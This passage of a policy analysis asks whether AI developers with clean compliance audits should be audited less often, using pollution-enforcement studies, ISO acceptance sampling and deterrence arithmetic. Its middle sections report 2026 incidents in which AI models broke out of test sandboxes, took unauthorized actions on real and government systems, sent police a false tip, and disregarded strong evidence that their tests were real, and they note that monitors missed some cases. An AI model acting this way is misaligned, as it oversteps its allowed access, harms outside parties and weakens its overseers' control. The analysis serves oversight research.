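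A regulator that could impose very large fines would need escalation less. When Blundell and colleagues set each violator's fine equal to the extra damage it caused, the average fine rose to $55,240 per plant per quarter, 173 times the original level, and damages fell by about 14 percent. Agencies rarely impose fines that large, because they would lose political support if they drove plants out of business over small infractions.

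Publicity also matters. During those years, the EPA kept a watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests. Research by Evans, cited by Blundell and colleagues, suggests that being on the list hurt plants more once it was published, because it drew the attention of local politicians and environmental groups. A published audit report could harm an AI developer in the same way, possibly much more than the fine would.

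### More inspections in Gujarat

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested more frequent inspections, not less frequent ones. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, describes the design in its project summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 highly polluting plants, and randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and 479 to the usual treatment. Each plant in the first group was to have one inspection at the start of the year and a 66 percent chance of another in each of the following three quarters, or about three a year. Inspectors could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

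Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. They attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be the dirtiest. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators.

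Finding a moderate violator may not have changed much anyway. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the costs of regulation fell mainly on extremely polluting plants, and that the average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the comparison group. In the terms used earlier, the trial raised the audit rate p, but the expected penalty f was probably close to zero for many plants, so the extra inspections gave them little reason to change.

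Duflo and colleagues then used a model to estimate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Unlike the small rise in compliance, which is an experimental result, this estimate comes from a simulation built on that result.

The trial gives some support to inspecting plants less often when they are probably clean. If extra visits to ordinary plants achieve little, removing some may do little harm, and inspectors could spend the time on worse plants. But the trial did not reduce visits to any plant. Even if a plant ignores a third inspection each year, it might still respond to losing its only one.

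The Gujarat regulator also based its choices on signs of current pollution, not just on how many inspections a plant had passed. But Duflo and colleagues found its information poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator that targeted audits of AI companies on similar signs would have less to go on, because outsiders may be able to see a plant's smoke but can't see a broken promise about a model used only inside a company.

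Kang and Silveira (2018) also found value in what regulators know about individual firms. They used changes in how California enforced its water pollution rules to estimate what dischargers gained from violations. Those gains differed greatly between firms and explained most of the variation in punishment. In their model, applying one policy to every firm would make violations more frequent and more uneven. This favors flexible enforcement, but such enforcement depends on the regulator knowing what a firm gains from violating (b), which a series of clean audits does not reveal.

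### How firms in good standing respond

A few other field studies are relevant to firms in good standing, though none tests a gradual reduction in inspections. Cason and Gangadharan summarize two of them. Helland found that regulators inspected US pulp and paper firms more often for one or two quarters after catching a violation, then returned to the normal rate. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly. Neither researcher could observe violations at uninspected sites.

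Blundell and colleagues cite a third, by Shimshack and Ward, which found that stricter enforcement can lead even compliant plants to cut their emissions, often to well below the legal limit. If a clean record made inspections rarer, such a plant might let its emissions rise back toward the limit and still pass every inspection. A regulator that looked only at passes and failures would not notice the change.

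An AI developer could drift in the same way. It might promise two layers of review before a release, carry out four while it expects close scrutiny, and drop to two once audits are rare. Its record would stay clean. An auditor could notice the decline earlier by recording how far the developer exceeded its promises as well as whether it kept them.

### Frequent small violations and rare severe ones

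Most of these results concern violations that are common enough to count. In the laboratory, participants violated in 15 to 93 percent of their choices, and no violation did more harm than another. Regulators repeatedly inspect petroleum storage sites and paper mills for routine breaches. If a regulator inspects such firms a little too rarely, it will see more violations within a few years and can inspect more often again.

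The Gujarat trial and the EPA study include serious violators, but they mostly measure harm that builds up steadily. A plant that emits several times the legal limit does so day after day, so an inspector who comes at any time has a fair chance of noticing. The EPA study's damage estimates cover six common pollutants, such as soot and sulfur dioxide. They are a good measure of the harm done when thousands of plants delay repairs, but they were not designed to measure the risk of a single large accident.

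A large Texas oil refinery in the EPA data had a sudden and serious release after a fairly good record. Blundell and colleagues report that it had committed only low-level violations for some time before 2011. Then, while staff were trying to make the plant more efficient, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other organic compounds. The refinery became a high priority violator, and in 2012 it paid double the usual fine for another small release. It returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

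This case shows that a serious failure can follow a mild record, but not how often, because nobody has counted the refineries with similar records and no leak. It is also unclear whether more inspections would have prevented the leak, since the mistake arose during new work on the plant and an inspector who came a month earlier might have found nothing wrong. The later investment does not prove that escalation worked, because the refinery might have made the repairs anyway after such an accident.

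The first point is the relevant one for AI, because the Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk. A developer could keep every small promise for years and then make a dangerous mistake with a new kind of model, as the refinery did during new work. Its clean audits would be evidence that it keeps small promises, but they would help predict such a mistake only if broken promises and dangerous mistakes had the same causes, such as careless managers or an overworked safety team.

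The small number of frontier developers makes it even harder to learn from experience. Suppose that less frequent audits doubled each firm's yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Among 100,000 plants, there would be about 100 more disasters a year, and the regulator would notice almost at once. Among five frontier developers over 20 years, the chance of seeing no disaster would be 90 percent with the original audits and 82 percent with the reduced ones.

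## Whether frontier AI development meets the conditions

Auditing a developer less often as its clean record grows is safe only if the developer has a lot to lose from a bad finding, its past conduct helps predict its future conduct, and audits find violations before the possible harm outgrows the evidence. No frontier developer has gone through a mandatory audit. But several disclosed serious safety failures in 2026, and the aftermath gives a first indication of whether these conditions hold.

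### What a safety failure costs a developer

In July 2026 OpenAI said its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described a similar case at Google, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists Meta as another company with such an incident.

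OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers over these failures. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Some customers may still have left, but a company losing them quickly would probably not turn new ones away.

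Losing staff may be a bigger worry. Siddiqui links OpenAI's growing caution to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, but without a count of who left and why, nobody can say how large this loss was. A loss of investment would be even harder to detect, because investors move money in and out of AI companies for many other reasons.

None of these companies lost permission to operate, either. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Anthropic's later disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. The federal review of new models was still voluntary in August, however. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed or paused some work, "but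 neither is stopping".

The clearest burdens were those the companies imposed on themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared on 18 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

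A strategic developer could avoid most such costs by keeping quiet and changing nothing. They therefore do little to deter it.

The best argument that developers have enough at stake is that the loss needed to deter a violation is small for companies of this size. In the earlier illustration, with a $1 million fine and an audit in one year out of three, a developer would give up a violation worth $10 million if a bad finding also cost it about $32 million in future profit. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that is 0.6 percent of a year's sales. It could lose that much if a few large business customers left.

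Customers in 2026 also had few alternatives, because several leading developers disclosed similar incidents within months of each other. A developer that failed an audit while its rivals passed might lose far more customers. Customers might also forgive a broken legal promise less easily than an accident during a test.

But the gain from a violation can be much larger than $10 million. If breaking a promise let a developer release a model months before a rival, and that lead was worth $300 million, deterrence would require a loss of about $1 billion. Nothing outsiders did in 2026 suggests they would impose a penalty that large. What a developer stands to lose is probably enough to deter routine corner-cutting, but it is doubtful that it would deter violations in the few decisions that matter most in a race.

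### Whether conduct on one model predicts conduct on the next

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security tests. The models ranged from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January, to the more capable Claude Mythos 5. The same outside partner built all four tests, and in each one a configuration error left the model connected to the internet even though it had been told it was not.

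This is good evidence that a company's weaknesses can outlast its models. An auditor who had examined how Anthropic checked its partners' test environments in January could have helped prevent the later incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported other misconfigured environments that models had used, but none of these led to a breach of outside systems.

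The models' behavior was less stable. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real-world behavior. Still, the gap suggests that a new model could be much safer or much more dangerous than findings about its predecessor indicate.

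The underlying faults Anthropic identified were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It had described milder forms of both in earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who tried a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access until it had built new tests. A clean audit based on the old tests would not have predicted these failures.

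The rules that auditors check against also changed quickly. OpenAI revised or added to its own several times within six months:

- On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. In the framework itself, OpenAI expects its approach to keep evolving and promises updates as its processes and the law change.
- On 18 August, the company announced wider monitoring. It had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. The new rule covered all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models above a certain capability use tools. It also planned changes to its Preparedness Framework, the older document that defines its risk thresholds.
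- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules that run from training to release, including a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These followed a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

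These changes mostly made the rules stricter, which a supporter of a taper could reasonably take as a sign of lasting commitment. But an audit checks whether a company keeps its promises, and stricter promises are harder to keep, which raises the gain from violating them (b in the model). A company that passed an audit under the May rules had not yet shown that it would use the extra computing power that the August rules require.

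A record is therefore most predictive of the parts of a company that change slowly, such as how it vets partners, who can stop a release and how it searches for past incidents. Even there, a change of leadership can make old findings obsolete.

### What four clean audits can prove

Suppose an audit of a certain developer has a fixed chance, θ, of finding a violation. The probability of n clean audits in a row is then (1 − θ)ⁿ. A common way to state how much such a record proves is to ask for the largest θ that would still produce it at least 5 percent of the time. For four audits:

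1. Set (1 − θ)⁴ = 0.05.
2. Take the fourth root of both sides, which gives 1 − θ = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.473.
3. So θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.527.

Four clean audits cannot rule out that a developer has a 53 percent chance of failing each audit, because such a developer would still pass four in a row one time in twenty. The 53 percent figure is the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure.

| Clean audits in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance that an audit finds a violation |
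|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

With annual audits from 2028, a developer would have four clean ones in 2031 at the earliest and 29 in 2056.

The bound applies to violations that audits find, so the bound on violations that occur is looser. If a developer commits violations in a share v of years and an audit detects them with probability d, then θ = vd. If d is 80 percent, the bound on v after four clean audits is 66 percent. If d is 50 percent, there is no bound, because a developer that committed violations every year would still have a 6 percent chance of passing all four audits.

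The calculation also assumes that θ stays the same each year and that one audit's result has no bearing on the next, and neither is likely. If the same auditor uses the same methods every year, it may overlook the same problem every year. In the extreme case, where later audits could only repeat the first result, four clean audits provide no more evidence than one, and the bound is 95 percent.

Old audits also become less informative as the company changes. As a rough illustration, if each audit counts half as much as the one a year later, four annual audits count as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 full audits, and the bound rises to about 80 percent. However long the record becomes, it never counts as more than two full audits, so the bound never falls below about 78 percent.

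The strongest reply is that each audit contains many tests. If an auditor checks 50 controls a year, of the kind Homewood and colleagues describe, a developer with four clean audits has passed 200 checks. If those checks were independent and identical, the upper bound on the failure rate of a single control would be about 1.5 percent. That would be useful evidence of how carefully the company carries out its routine duties. But controls in one company tend to fail together, for example when a safety team is understaffed, and the promise to hold back a dangerous model may be tested only once in four years.

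A regulator may also start with some trust. If it considers every value of θ equally likely at the outset, then after four clean audits it would expect the next one to find a violation with a probability of 1 in 6. That is much lower than 53 percent because it is a best estimate, not a cautious limit. Starting with more trust gives a lower figure, but one that depends mainly on the regulator's initial assumption about the company.

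Pooling the results of several developers is of limited help, because it assumes that they are equally reliable, and a taper is supposed to distinguish reliable developers from unreliable ones. Five developers with four clean audits each have 20 between them, which gives a bound of 14 percent if all five share the same θ.

### What auditors and the public can see

Anthropic found the January incident described in its assessment only in August. It had first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, and found three incidents, but that search missed a group of tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which was about to investigate, and then found the January incident, the fourth. This supports outside scrutiny, because preparing for it led staff to an incident that the company's own review had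 missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the search found no further case as severe as the first four.

No audit team could do this by hand. The three incidents from the first search comprised six runs. If each run was one transcript, an auditor who picked 10,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had a 36 percent chance of picking any of the six. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work by the model, so an auditor who did pick one might not have recognized the problem. An auditor of a frontier developer has to rely on automated searches, and probably on the developer's own tools, which makes much of the audit a check on whether those tools work. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

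A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases in which the company's models had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier incidents.

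One of them was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The company notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

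An audit in August would have found no report of the tip, because nobody at the company knew about it. Even an auditor who found the tip might have given a clean result, since compliance audits check whether a developer kept its promises, and a safety framework about catastrophic risk may make none about web forms. The case is more useful as evidence about timing, because it shows that even a developer that looks for problems and publishes them can take ten weeks to notice one. An auditor should therefore treat the most recent months of any record as incomplete.

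A developer's first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that they were not, and it regretted relying so much on the models' own account. It also acknowledged that it had seen no sign of misbehavior this severe in testing before release.

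In other cases, outsiders alerted the company or the public to a problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety report that corrected an earlier one, and a separate security flaw that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained within 90 minutes. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, Google kept its May incident quiet for months, and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report it.

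Visibility is arguably better in AI than in most industries, because developers' logs let a later audit find events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. But less frequent audits would mean fewer of these conversations, and staff who leave between audits take their knowledge with them.

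The public sees much less than the auditor. In October, Anthropic left out the names of the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave fewer details for the same reason. These are good reasons, but without the names and details, readers can't check whether the impact really was minimal. In the Philadelphia case, readers could compare two accounts because the police issued their own statement.

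Redaction works better when someone independent has seen the full text. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act against the company's interests, and Anthropic released it with a review by METR. For a later risk report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic planned to show the redacted passages to technical staff and some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

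A redacted audit report can still show the public whether an audit took place, how many deviations it found and whether the developer corrected them. But outsiders can't tell how serious those deviations were if the developer had to remove the details. Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Reducing the frequency of audits as a clean record grows would require the regulator to see the unredacted report.

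### When possible harm grows faster than trust

Each clean audit lowers the probability that a developer is strategic, but its models may become more dangerous over the same years. Expected harm falls as the clean record grows only if that probability falls faster than the danger rises.

R is again the developer's reputation, so the odds that the developer is strategic are (1 − R)/R. If an audit exposes a strategic developer with probability k and never accuses an honest one, a clean audit multiplies these odds by 1 − k. Suppose the harm a strategic developer could do grows by a factor g between audits.

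When R is close to 1, the odds and the probability that the developer is strategic are almost equal, so expected harm changes by a factor of g(1 − k). It falls only if

g < 1/(1 − k)

For k = 0.3 the limit is about 1.43, so if possible harm grows by more than 43 percent between audits, expected harm rises even if every audit is clean.

The limit is stricter for a developer with a weaker reputation, because the probability falls more slowly than the odds. The exact condition is g < (1 − k(1 − R))/(1 − k).

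| Chance that an audit exposes a strategic developer (k) | Limit on g when R is close to 100% | Limit on g when R is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 3.00 |

The value k = 0.3 is illustrative but plausible for a moderately deep audit. It would apply if a strategic developer broke the rules in 60 percent of years and audits caught half of the violations.

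Less frequent audits make the condition harder to meet because harm has longer to grow between them. With annual audits and k = 0.3, the condition allows possible harm to grow by up to 43 percent a year. If audits happen every three years and examine only the latest year, the limit drops to about 13 percent a year. If each audit covers all three years equally well, k rises to about 0.66 and the yearly limit returns to 43 percent, which is another reason to preserve records.

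Nobody has measured g for frontier AI, but movement up developers' own risk scales gives a rough idea of the pace. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", which includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets with little guidance. These assessments were eight months apart, less than the interval between annual audits.

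A step on such a scale does not translate directly into a multiple of expected harm, and safeguards can improve at the same time. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If defenses keep up, g could be close to or below 1. Audits may also improve, which would raise k.

But the condition is demanding enough that the uncertainty matters. If k is 0.3 and possible harm doubles each year, four clean annual audits leave expected harm at almost four times its starting level. If possible harm grows by 20 percent a year, expected harm falls by half. A regulator would need to know which growth rate is closer to the truth before treating four clean audits as a reason to audit less often, and the audit record doesn't provide that information.

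### A developer that expects a short future

The value of good standing, V, depends on how long a developer expects to benefit from it. A company that believes it will soon gain a decisive lead over its rivals, or that AI will soon radically change the economy, has less reason to protect its good standing under the current rules.

Suppose good standing is worth π a year in profit, and each year there is a probability h that the present situation continues for another year. If the developer loses that profit from the following year on, then

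V = πδh / (1 − δh)

The table uses a π of $100 million, a discount factor of 0.9, and audits that happen in one year out of three and find every violation. It leaves out the fine.

| Chance that the situation lasts another year (all figures are illustrations) | Value of good standing | Complying pays if violating saves less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $900 million | $300 million |
| 80% | $257 million | $86 million |
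| 50% | $82 million | $27 million |

A developer that sees a 50% chance of such a break each year is about eleven times easier to tempt than one that expects none, even under the same fines and audit schedule.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that many experts expect the most capable systems to exceed human performance on most tasks "within the coming years". This forecast may be wrong, but deterrence depends on whether a developer's managers believe it when they decide whether to keep a promise.

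The effect could also go the other way. A developer that expects AI to become enormously profitable has more to lose from being shut out of the market just before that happens. If the yearly profit at stake were $1 billion instead of $100 million, the limit in the last row would be $273 million, nearly as high as in the first row. This works only if a bad finding can shut the company out, which it cannot do in Illinois. A close race also raises the gain from violating, since a few months' lead may seem decisive.

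The companies show some signs of thinking beyond the next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui, and several developers signed a joint letter about pacing their work. But talking about a pause is easy, and a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down but feel unable to do so alone.

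The horizon also matters for the regulator, because it can punish an old violation only if it can still act in a later year. If a violation could cause irreversible damage, a thorough audit three years later would be too late. Audits would have to take place before the decisions that could cause such damage, whatever the developer's record.

### What fewer audits would gain

Good conduct deserves some reward, and an honest developer could reasonably complain if ten clean audits did not make later ones less frequent. The prospect of fewer audits would also give managers a concrete reason to fund compliance work. But any reduction would have to depend on what independent auditors found and how the developer dealt with it. If officials instead counted disclosed incidents against a company, they would favor developers that search less or stay silent. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million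 transcripts and published what it found, so its list of known failures is longer than if it had not looked.

Saving money is a weaker argument for less frequent audits, because audit fees are small for companies of this size. Homewood and colleagues note that reviews also take up the time of senior managers, lawyers and interviewed staff, and that some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is. They are hardest on smaller developers, many of which the Illinois audit requirement does not cover anyway.

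Security is a better reason to limit visits. An auditor may see how a developer protects its model weights, and a leak could do more damage than the violation the auditor was looking for. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone learned of a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One.

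Auditing every three years instead of every year would cut the number of visits by two thirds, but each audit would need access to three years of records, so the exposure of confidential information would not fall as much. Developers can also reduce the risk with measures such as secure reading rooms and logs of every file an auditor opens. Reviews also find security weaknesses, and Homewood and colleagues think this benefit may outweigh the risk.

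The shortage of auditors is the strongest argument for a taper. A hypothetical team that spends two months a year auditing each of five developers would gain an average of four months a year if three of them earned a move to one audit every three years. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents runs for an initial eight weeks, so the team could use the saved time for two investigations of that length every year. After a year like 2026, investigating a known failure would probably reveal more than a fifth routine audit of a company that had passed four. The taper would bring this benefit only if someone assigned the saved months to investigations and kept paying the team to do them.

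## How a tapering schedule could avoid a sharp drop

Freeing auditors' time is worthwhile only if the developers they visit less often keep complying. Whether they do depends on how far the audit rate falls, because near the deterrence threshold p* a small further cut can give them more to gain from violating than from complying.

For an illustration, suppose that violating saves a developer $11 million a year, the fine f is $1 million and the value of good standing V is $99 million. An audit finds an existing violation half the time (d = 0.5) and examines only the year in which it takes place. The developer complies if b ≤ pd(f + V), so the threshold is

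p* = b / (d(f + V)) = 11 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.22

In the table, V stays fixed while the audit rate falls. The last column, 1/(pd), is the average time before an audit finds a violation that continues from year to year.

| Audit rate (all figures are illustrations) | Audits per decade | Complying pays if violating saves less than | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $50 million a year | 2 years |
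| 0.5 | 5 | $25 million a year | 4 years |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | $12.5 million a year | 8 years |
| 0.20 | 2 | $10 million a year | 10 years |

This developer is still better off complying after audits are cut from 1 to 0.25 a year. Cutting them further, to 0.20 a year, saves only one more audit every 20 years but makes the developer better off violating.

Even the cut to 0.25 is risky, because nobody can measure b, d or V precisely. If violating saved $13 million instead of $11 million, the threshold would be 0.26 and the developer would violate. Auditors would then take eight years on average to detect the violation. If the estimates are right, some violations would still happen by mistake, which no penalty can deter, and they would last four times as long as under annual audits.

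Each further halving of the audit rate also saves fewer audits and delays detection by longer. Going from 1 audit a year to 0.5 saves five audits per decade and adds two years to the average time to detection, while going from 0.5 to 0.25 saves half as many audits and adds four years.

### A cut the developer can see coming

Suppose a law promises to cut the audit rate from 1 to 0.20 after four clean annual audits. During those four years, violating would save the developer in the example $11 million a year but cost it $50 million in expected penalties, so it complies even if it is strategic. In the fifth year the expected penalty falls to $10 million, less than it saves by violating, so a strategic developer starts to violate.

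The four clean audits could not have shown whether the developer was honest, because an honest developer and a strategic one both comply, and so pass, while audits are annual. The probability that the developer is honest (R) is therefore the same after the fourth audit as before the first. The better annual audits deter violations, the less we can learn from their results about what a developer would do if audits were less frequent.

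Keeping the date of the cut in audits secret would not help much, because the developer would eventually notice the lower rate and could start breaking the rules then. The new rate still needs to be high enough to deter a developer that has been waiting for the cut.

### How manufacturers earn lighter inspection

Buyers of mass-produced goods have used something like a taper for decades. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. The main international standard for this is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 2859-1. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) traces it to a US military standard and to ideas about sampling from the Second World War.

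Inspection starts at a normal level and can become tightened or reduced. IFS's *Acceptance Sampling*, a guide for users of the company's business software, gives the rules in the standard's 1999 edition:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened to discontinued | They reject five lots while inspection is tightened |
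| Discontinued to tightened | Quality has improved and the responsible authority approves |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score is at least 30, production is steady and the responsible authority approves |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one lot, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |

SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* has the same numbers.

The switching score measures how comfortably a supplier has been passing. If the inspector takes one sample per lot and the plan allows two or more defective items in it, a lot adds 3 points only if it would also have passed at the next stricter quality level. If the plan allows one defective item or none, each accepted lot adds 2 points. Any other result resets the score to zero. Reduced inspection requires 30 points, so a supplier needs at least 10 good lots in a row under the first rule or 15 under the second.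 One bad lot ends reduced inspection.

Under reduced inspection, the inspector still checks every lot but takes a smaller sample. ISO (1999) notes that this makes it harder to tell good lots from bad ones. Skipping whole lots is a separate and more demanding step. ISO (2005) lets inspectors check one lot in two, three, four or five, chosen at random, but never fewer than one in five, however good the supplier's record. To qualify, a product needs at least 10 accepted lots in a row and a score of 50 within 20 lots, where a lot adds at most 5 points. The score returns to zero whenever the frequency changes, so the product must build it up again before each further reduction.

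Skipping stops if an inspected lot fails or passes too narrowly. According to IFS, the supplier can resume skipping after four to six good lots in a row with a score of at least 18, but at the next higher inspection frequency. If the supplier doesn't meet these conditions within six lots, inspectors go back to checking every lot.

The third edition of ISO 2859-1 adds skipping to the main standard (ISO, 2026). *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* describes skipping as another step in the switching rules (Vandenbemden, 2026).

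### Why training runs are not like factory lots

These rules assume a long series of similar lots. The 2026 edition is meant for lots from one producer using one production process. The skip-lot standard requires a stable design and reason to believe that uninspected lots are as good as the rest. By default, the supplier must have been producing for six months and submitting at least one lot a month.

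A frontier developer does only a few large training runs, and tends to change the data, methods and computing power each time. The fifth run may be the first to produce a model able to attack well-defended computer networks. Finding nothing wrong with the first four does not make the fifth similar to them. Clean audits would also accumulate too slowly, since a developer audited annually from 2028 would not have its tenth until 2037.

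A separate standard, ISO (2020), covers single lots and series too short for the switching rules. Under it, inspectors judge each lot without credit for earlier ones. Small lots need relatively large samples. To guard against a defect rate of 5 percent in a lot of 1,000 items, the inspector checks 80 and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. In a lot of 25, the inspector checks every item.

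The skip-lot standard also excludes any product that can have critical defects, the most serious kind. Acceptance sampling tolerates a small share of bad items, which is reasonable for capacitors, but a safeguard against a catastrophe is more like the products the standard excludes.

The comparison works better for a developer's routine paperwork. ISO lists records and administrative procedures among the things its sampling plans can cover. A developer may approve thousands of requests for access to sensitive systems every year, all under the same procedure. An auditor could treat each month's approvals as a lot, check 125 of them at first, and check perhaps 50 after ten good months. (These sample sizes are an illustration.)

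### A floor with room for error

A floor for frontier AI has to be well above the estimated threshold. In the example, suppose that violating saves 25 percent more than officials think, and that both the detection probability and the value of good standing are 25 percent lower. Then

p* = 13.75 / (0.375 × 75.25) ≈ 0.49

Three moderate errors together raise the threshold from 0.22 to 0.49. A floor of 0.5 would still be above it, but errors of only 10 percent in all three numbers would raise the threshold to 0.30, which is already above a floor of 0.25. The laboratory experiments are another reason to set the floor well above the threshold, because participants complied only some of the time when complying paid slightly better.

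No floor on audit frequency can deter every violation. With these numbers, a violation worth $60 million would be profitable even under annual audits. When a developer could gain that much by breaking a promise, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model, an auditor would have to check compliance before the release.

An average audit rate above the floor isn't enough if the dates are known, because auditing every second year leaves no chance of an audit in the years between. A yearly public draw, held after the year has ended, would avoid this. Suppose the draw gives an even chance of an audit, and officials always order one if the previous year had none. The chance of an audit is then never below one half, and audits are never more than two years apart. If x is the long-run share of years with an audit, then x = (1 − x) + x/2, so x is two thirds. The share is above one half because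 an audit always follows a year without one.

Random audits would also be practical at a smaller scale. A full compliance audit takes weeks of preparation, but an auditor could give a developer two days to produce the complete logs for one randomly chosen week. This would test whether the developer keeps its records in order when no audit is due, though it would not replace a full audit.

### Slow reductions and quick restoration

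Reducing the rate in small steps limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If the true threshold is 0.6 and the rate goes from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the developer starts violating when the rate reaches 0.5, and an audit finds the violation after four years on average. If the rate had gone straight to 0.20, finding the violation would have taken ten years on average.

But lowering the audit rate in small steps is a poor way to discover that an estimate is wrong, because the evidence comes too late to correct it. If audits catch half of all violations, officials would need five clean audits at the new rate to rule out yearly violations with 95 percent confidence. At 0.5 audits a year, that would take ten years. The schedule therefore needs a margin for error from the start.

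Returning a developer to annual audits should be much easier than making its audits less frequent, as in acceptance sampling, where one rejected lot ends reduced inspection. Some developers will be returned to annual audits unfairly. If an audit wrongly reports a material deviation 5 percent of the time, an honest developer has a 14 percent chance of this happening over three audits. But the mistake adds only a few audits, so officials can act on weaker evidence than they would need for a large fine.

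Only clean audits should earn a reduction, since years without an audit provide no evidence about the developer. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) gives a further reason. It studies a game in which an inspector can check at most one of two firms per period and wants as few violations as possible. In the best scheme, a firm gains tokens when the inspector checks it and finds that it complied, and loses tokens when she doesn't check it. She is less likely to check the firm with more tokens next time.

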